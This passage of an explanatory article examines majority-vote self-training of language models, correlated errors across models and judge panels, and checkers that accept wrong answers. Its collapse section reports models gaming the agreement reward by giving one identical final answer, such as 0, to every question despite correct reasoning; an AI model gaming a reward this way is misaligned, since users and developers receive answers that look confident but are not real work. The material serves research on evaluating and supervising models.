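The errors cancel only if they have little in common. When the researchers reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, the expected direction of the update stayed the same. But when they used a rule based on reply length to choose which 20% to reverse, the update's cosine similarity to the correct direction fell to 0.29. A misconception that affects many questions could distort the update in a similar way.

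Training a model on its majority answers to one set of questions can correct its majority answers to other questions. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which were in the training set. After 20 updates with majority answers as labels, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. About 4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong.

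Over all of MATH-500, training with majority labels raised single-sample accuracy by 23.7 points but raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote only from 74.7% to 77.2%. Training with correct labels raised the vote's accuracy to 84.5%. Majority labels thus mostly brought a single sample closer to what a vote could already achieve. These results come from short runs of a single Qwen model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) also reports only a limited gain over the original vote from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on test questions.

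### Collapse

A model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues saw this happen on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems. Accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as fast as it did in training with correct labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, then fell sharply while the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer each time.

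In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a Qwen2.5-3B model was asked how much sugar a solution needed and how fast a wheel could spin. Its reasoning reached the right results, 68.4 grams and a formula for the speed, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both questions. It received the full reward because all its samples also answered 0.

The two-question example cannot produce this kind of failure because it treats the questions separately, so the majority answer on A stays correct. In a real model, the questions share weights, so training on one can improve answers to another but can also spread a single answer to all of them.

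Collapse is hard to avoid by adjusting the settings. When He and colleagues varied the temperature, batch size, number of samples and penalty strength, nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Their most stable combination lasted about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

Training on a small set of questions seems safer but doesn't rule out collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and suggest that the samples for each problem soon became unanimous, which stops further updates. But in the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B collapsed on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where they had started with accuracies of 0.8% and 0.3%. On 1,351 mathematics questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the method lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9% but raised that of the larger Qwen2.5-7B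 from 72.4% to 76.1%. Llama 3.2 3B also collapsed on these questions, despite starting at 43.5%, so collapse isn't limited to models that start with very low accuracy.

### Ways to delay or prevent it

The simplest protection is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, with correct answers, and accuracy on this set peaked at about the same point in training as on their other tests. This method still needs labelled problems, though fewer than 200.

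They also took all the majority labels from the starting model and never updated them. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Because the labels differ between questions, a model can no longer earn the full reward by giving every question the same answer. In tests by Wilson and colleagues, however, labels from the starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them gave much less of the improvement that correct labels would give.

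A third approach used agreement to choose the training questions. Shafayat and colleagues kept the one-third of DAPO questions on which the starting model's answers agreed most. The model kept improving over three passes and reached about the same accuracy as one trained on the full set with correct labels. Choosing the easiest third by the model's actual success rate also worked, but choosing by agreement found suitable questions without an answer key, which is some of the best evidence in favour of agreement.

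Other methods change the reward:

- *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses rephrased questions as well as the originals. On three Qwen models, its voting accuracy stayed stable while that of ordinary majority training fell sharply.
- *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the majority is strong, and adds negative labels to rule out unlikely answers.
- Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best of three rivals in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but still collapsed on AIME 2025 with the same two models.

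Caution about close votes makes sense because another batch might produce a different label. It doesn't help with a question like B after a few rounds, when the wrong answer has a large majority. Wang and colleagues state that without outside supervision, it is generally impossible to identify the questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong.

### Agreement after it has been rewarded

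Training on majority labels makes agreement weaker evidence. Before training, ten samples are about 18 times as likely to agree unanimously on the favourite answer to A as on the favourite answer to B. After five rounds, they are only about 1.2 times as likely, because unanimity has become common on both. An observer who doesn't know which favourite is right therefore loses almost all the information that unanimity used to provide. In a fully collapsed model, the likelihood ratio is 1, so unanimity provides no information.

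Statistical certificates become easier to obtain for the same reason. *Certified Self-Consistency* presents this as a benefit of test-time training. Certifying the wrong answer to B takes about 200 samples before training and about 7 after five rounds.

Ordinary later training can also make a model's answers less varied, but training on the majority answer rewards agreement directly. A developer who then wants to use agreement as a confidence score has to remeasure how often unanimous answers are right, using questions with known answers that were not part of the training. Keeping a copy of the starting model would also be useful, because its samples would still split on question B, where the trained model's almost never do.

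## Evidence from outside the model

More samples, reworded prompts and training on majority answers all draw on what one model has already learned. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that where nobody can check the answers, progress requires either outside grounding or some way to make errors less alike. On this view, a new source helps if its mistakes have different causes from the model's. A misprint in the training text may lead a model to date a bridge to 1913, but it has no effect on the city's records of the bridge's opening.

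A matching answer from another source is stronger evidence if that source seldom repeats the model's wrong answers. Suppose a source agrees with 80% of the model's right answers. If it repeats only 2% of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the odds that an answer is right 40-fold. If it learned from the same text and repeats half of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the odds only 1.6-fold. A source may repeat few of the model's mistakes because its own mistakes have different causes, or simply because it is more accurate.

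### How often two models share a mistake

Published figures on shared mistakes seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the public leaderboard Helm. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average.

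The two figures measure different things:

| | The 9.6% figure | The 60% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Questions included | Those that one model gets wrong in every sample | Those that both models get wrong |
| What counts as a match | The other model gives the same wrong answer consistently | Both models choose the same wrong option once |
| Type of answer | Free text | One of four options |
| Models compared | One pair from different families | All pairs among 71 models |
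| Rate expected from random wrong answers | Close to 0 | 33% |

Both could be true of the same two models. Suppose one model gives 100 self-consistent wrong answers, and a second model gets 60 of those questions right and 40 wrong. If 24 of the second model's 40 wrong answers match the first model's, the two agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If the second model gives only 10 of those 24 answers in every sample, the overlap by Tan and colleagues' measure is 10 of 100, or 10%.

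Someone who uses one model to confirm another needs a third number, the share of all the first model's errors that the second repeats, which is 24% in this example. The 60% figure is more useful for predicting a vote among many models, because it describes how concentrated their wrong answers are.

Kim and colleagues also found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error, and such questions make up a larger part of an accurate model's few errors.

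Multiple-choice questions can also make models agree for reasons unrelated to their knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The correlation between some pairs of models reached 0.35, although the strings had no correct answer. But models share errors outside multiple choice too. On 53% of the MATH problems that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer.

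### What one other model adds

Tan and colleagues used a second model to detect self-consistent errors without asking it for an answer. They gave it the question and the first model's reply, and trained a classifier to predict from its internal state whether the reply was wrong. They then combined this classifier's score with that of a classifier trained on the first model's internal state:

error score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second model

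The weight λ was chosen on separate questions with known answers. Adding Qwen2.5-14B raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for detecting self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ's science questions. Across four models, two datasets and two ways of training the classifiers, the gains ranged from about 0.01 to 0.10.

Some of the gain comes from using a more capable model. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier on its own internal state scored 0.825. A classifier on Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family, scored 0.869 alone, and the best λ was 1, so the smaller model's state added nothing. The result with Llama 3.2 3B is better evidence that different models miss different errors. Its classifier scored 0.813 alone, slightly below Qwen2.5-7B's own, but combining the two raised the score to 0.845.

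The method needs labelled answers and access to both models' internal states. Saluru combined two commercial models on video questions without either. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each question three times, and when its answers differed, the system used an answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini's answers differed on 207 of 1,001 questions, and using Claude's answers for those raised accuracy to 68.4%, compared with 67.0% for Gemini's best run. On a separate set of 172 questions, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 82.0%, a gain of about three questions.

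Gemini's best run got about 330 of the 1,001 questions wrong. Even if all 207 disputed questions were among them, at least 123 errors were unanimous and were never sent to Claude. Using disagreement to decide when to ask another model therefore takes little compute, but it misses the unanimous errors, for which an outside opinion matters most.

The gain may also come from the different inputs rather than the different models. Gemini received the whole video, while Claude received 24 still images from it. With 48 images, accuracy on the smaller set fell to 78.4%, below Gemini's best run, so the result depends heavily on the number of images.

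### Panels of many models

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 0.905, while a majority vote among all 15 reached only 0.843. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (That figure would be inflated if it included questions that only one model missed, since a single model always agrees with itself.)

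Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is right for someone who already knows which model is best. For someone who doesn't, voting protects against picking a weak model. The 15 models had an average accuracy of 0.746, and the vote beat 11 of them. Testing the models on a few hundred questions with known answers would give the same protection and cost less in the long run.

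They also infer that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But 15 random guesses per question would include a correct answer for 98.7% of them.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies as judges. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the most common one among 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so by the effective-votes formula the nine judges count as 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

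The panel's unanimous answers are a better guide to how strongly its agreement indicates a right answer. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those answers were right. Combined with Kohli's other figures, this implies that the panel was unanimous on about 40% of the pairs it got right and 10% of those it got wrong. Unanimity multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 3.9. The multiplier for 50 unanimous samples from GPT-4.1 on GPQA was 1.6, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

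Some of the shared errors may be reasonable interpretations. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and a judge that gave a defensible minority reading counted as wrong. The judges also shared a clear bias towards answering "contradiction". That answer made up about half of the wrong answers on pairs that all nine missed, although it was the reference answer for only 16.5% of pairs.

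Using different models reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models count as 3.51 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, compared different models with repeated samples from one model. They had 28 models accept or reject claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. They assumed that each vote depends on a hidden score and estimated the correlation between these scores, which is usually higher than the correlation between the errors. For samples from the same model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. For open models from different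 families, the average was about 0.6.

If every voter has accuracy p and every pair of hidden scores has correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited majority vote is

long-run error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Voters who are each right 80% of the time would still have a long-run error of about 18% at a correlation of 0.84 and 14% at 0.6. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that under the same assumptions, no other way of combining the answers can get below this floor. As with the earlier error floors, the result depends on the assumed bell curve as well as on the correlation.

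Turkmen and colleagues also show that if errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When models share errors, a less accurate one can be a better addition. In one of their examples, a mixed panel with an average accuracy of 72% answered a question about nerve cells correctly, while a panel averaging 81% got it wrong because most of its GPT models made the same mistake.

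### Using a checker to find the right sample

A checker tests answers, so it can pick out a right answer that appears only once in 250 samples, even though a vote would discard it. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof assistant, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Neither becomes more likely to accept a wrong answer when the model repeats it.

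*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much repeated sampling with an outside checker could improve the models of the time. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. MATH had no such checker. As the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems that Llama 3 8B answered correctly at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but choosing an answer by voting or with a model trained to score answers raised accuracy from 40.5% to 41.4% at most.

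The 56% figure applies only when a developer already has tests that recognise a correct repair, because the benchmark's tests both selected and scored the solutions. Similarly, a proof assistant can establish that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means the same as the original question, so a model that translates the question wrongly can produce a valid proof of the wrong claim.

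### When the checker makes mistakes

A checker's false acceptances limit what more samples can achieve. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the chance that the checker accepts a right attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the accuracy of a system that submits one of the accepted attempts at random. As the number of attempts grows, accuracy on a question approaches

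accuracy ceiling = pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f)

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being right and the checker accepts every right one:

| Attempts | No wrong attempts accepted | 1% of wrong attempts accepted | 5% of wrong attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 84% | 51% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 84% | 51% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that checkers sometimes accept wrong solutions, and that this limits accuracy however many attempts the model makes. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the harm from accepting wrong solutions. When the model cannot solve a problem, each further attempt raises the risk of accepting a wrong solution. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong attempts, it accepts at least one 40% of the time after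 10 attempts and more than 99% of the time after 100.

The wrong programs that better models write are also harder to catch. Iyengar used a more thorough set of tests to find the wrong programs that passed the original tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a strong model's mistakes affect only unusual inputs, which a short list of tests leaves out.

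A strong model can still be the safer choice because it writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs. Its accuracy ceiling is then 88%. A strong model that is right 90% of the time beats that with a single attempt, and its ceiling is 97% even if the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs. This fits the conclusion of Stroebl and colleagues that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a sufficiently strong one.

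Language models can also check answers, but they may find the same wrong ones convincing. Iyengar examined eight language models' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the models. A single judge, chosen at random, accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.8. A majority vote of nine such calls accepted 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones, so the multiplier barely changed. On GPQA's science questions, the judges were less likely to accept the same wrong answers, and nine calls raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points over one call, depending on the number of answers to choose from.

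Checkers can also reject right answers. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming problems in one benchmark rejected some of the benchmark's own correct solutions. Extra attempts can make up for such rejections, but a system with only one attempt loses the right answer. When Iyengar used a language model to accept or reject one attempt at each software problem in a set, the share solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.

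### Documents as a check

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant passages to the prompt. It can correct a repeated error that comes from a missing, outdated or misremembered fact, if the search finds a document with the right information and the model uses it. In the Colombian test, retrieval should clearly help with some of the questions that almost every model missed, because they concerned a 2014 resolution whose text was not in the prompt or a 2024 court ruling too recent for the models' training data. Taking more samples could not supply the contents of a ruling that the models had never seen.

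Checking documents can also reveal invented sources. When the models wrote free-text answers about Colombian law, only about half of the laws and other norms they cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong ones or did not exist. Looking up each citation in an official register would catch the nonexistent ones, but someone would have to read those that exist to check whether they support the answer.

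Retrieval repeats an error when the retrieved document contains it. If the model learned from an encyclopaedia that the bridge opened in 1913, a search might return a web page that copied the same encyclopaedia. The page would give that date even if it were wrong, so its agreement with the model is not new evidence. The city's records would be a better check because their errors would have other causes.

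A correct document doesn't help if the model misreads it. In the earlier test with contracts, the models were given the relevant text, and many of their errors still recurred in all twelve calls. Manrique and colleagues cite tests in which commercial legal research tools in the United States answered incorrectly 17% to 33% of the time despite using retrieval. Those figures don't separate errors caused by bad searches from errors caused by misreading.

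If every sample receives the same retrieved passage, the passage becomes another shared cause of their answers, and a wrong date in it could make them all agree on that date. Giving the samples different documents would reduce this problem only if the documents had separate origins.
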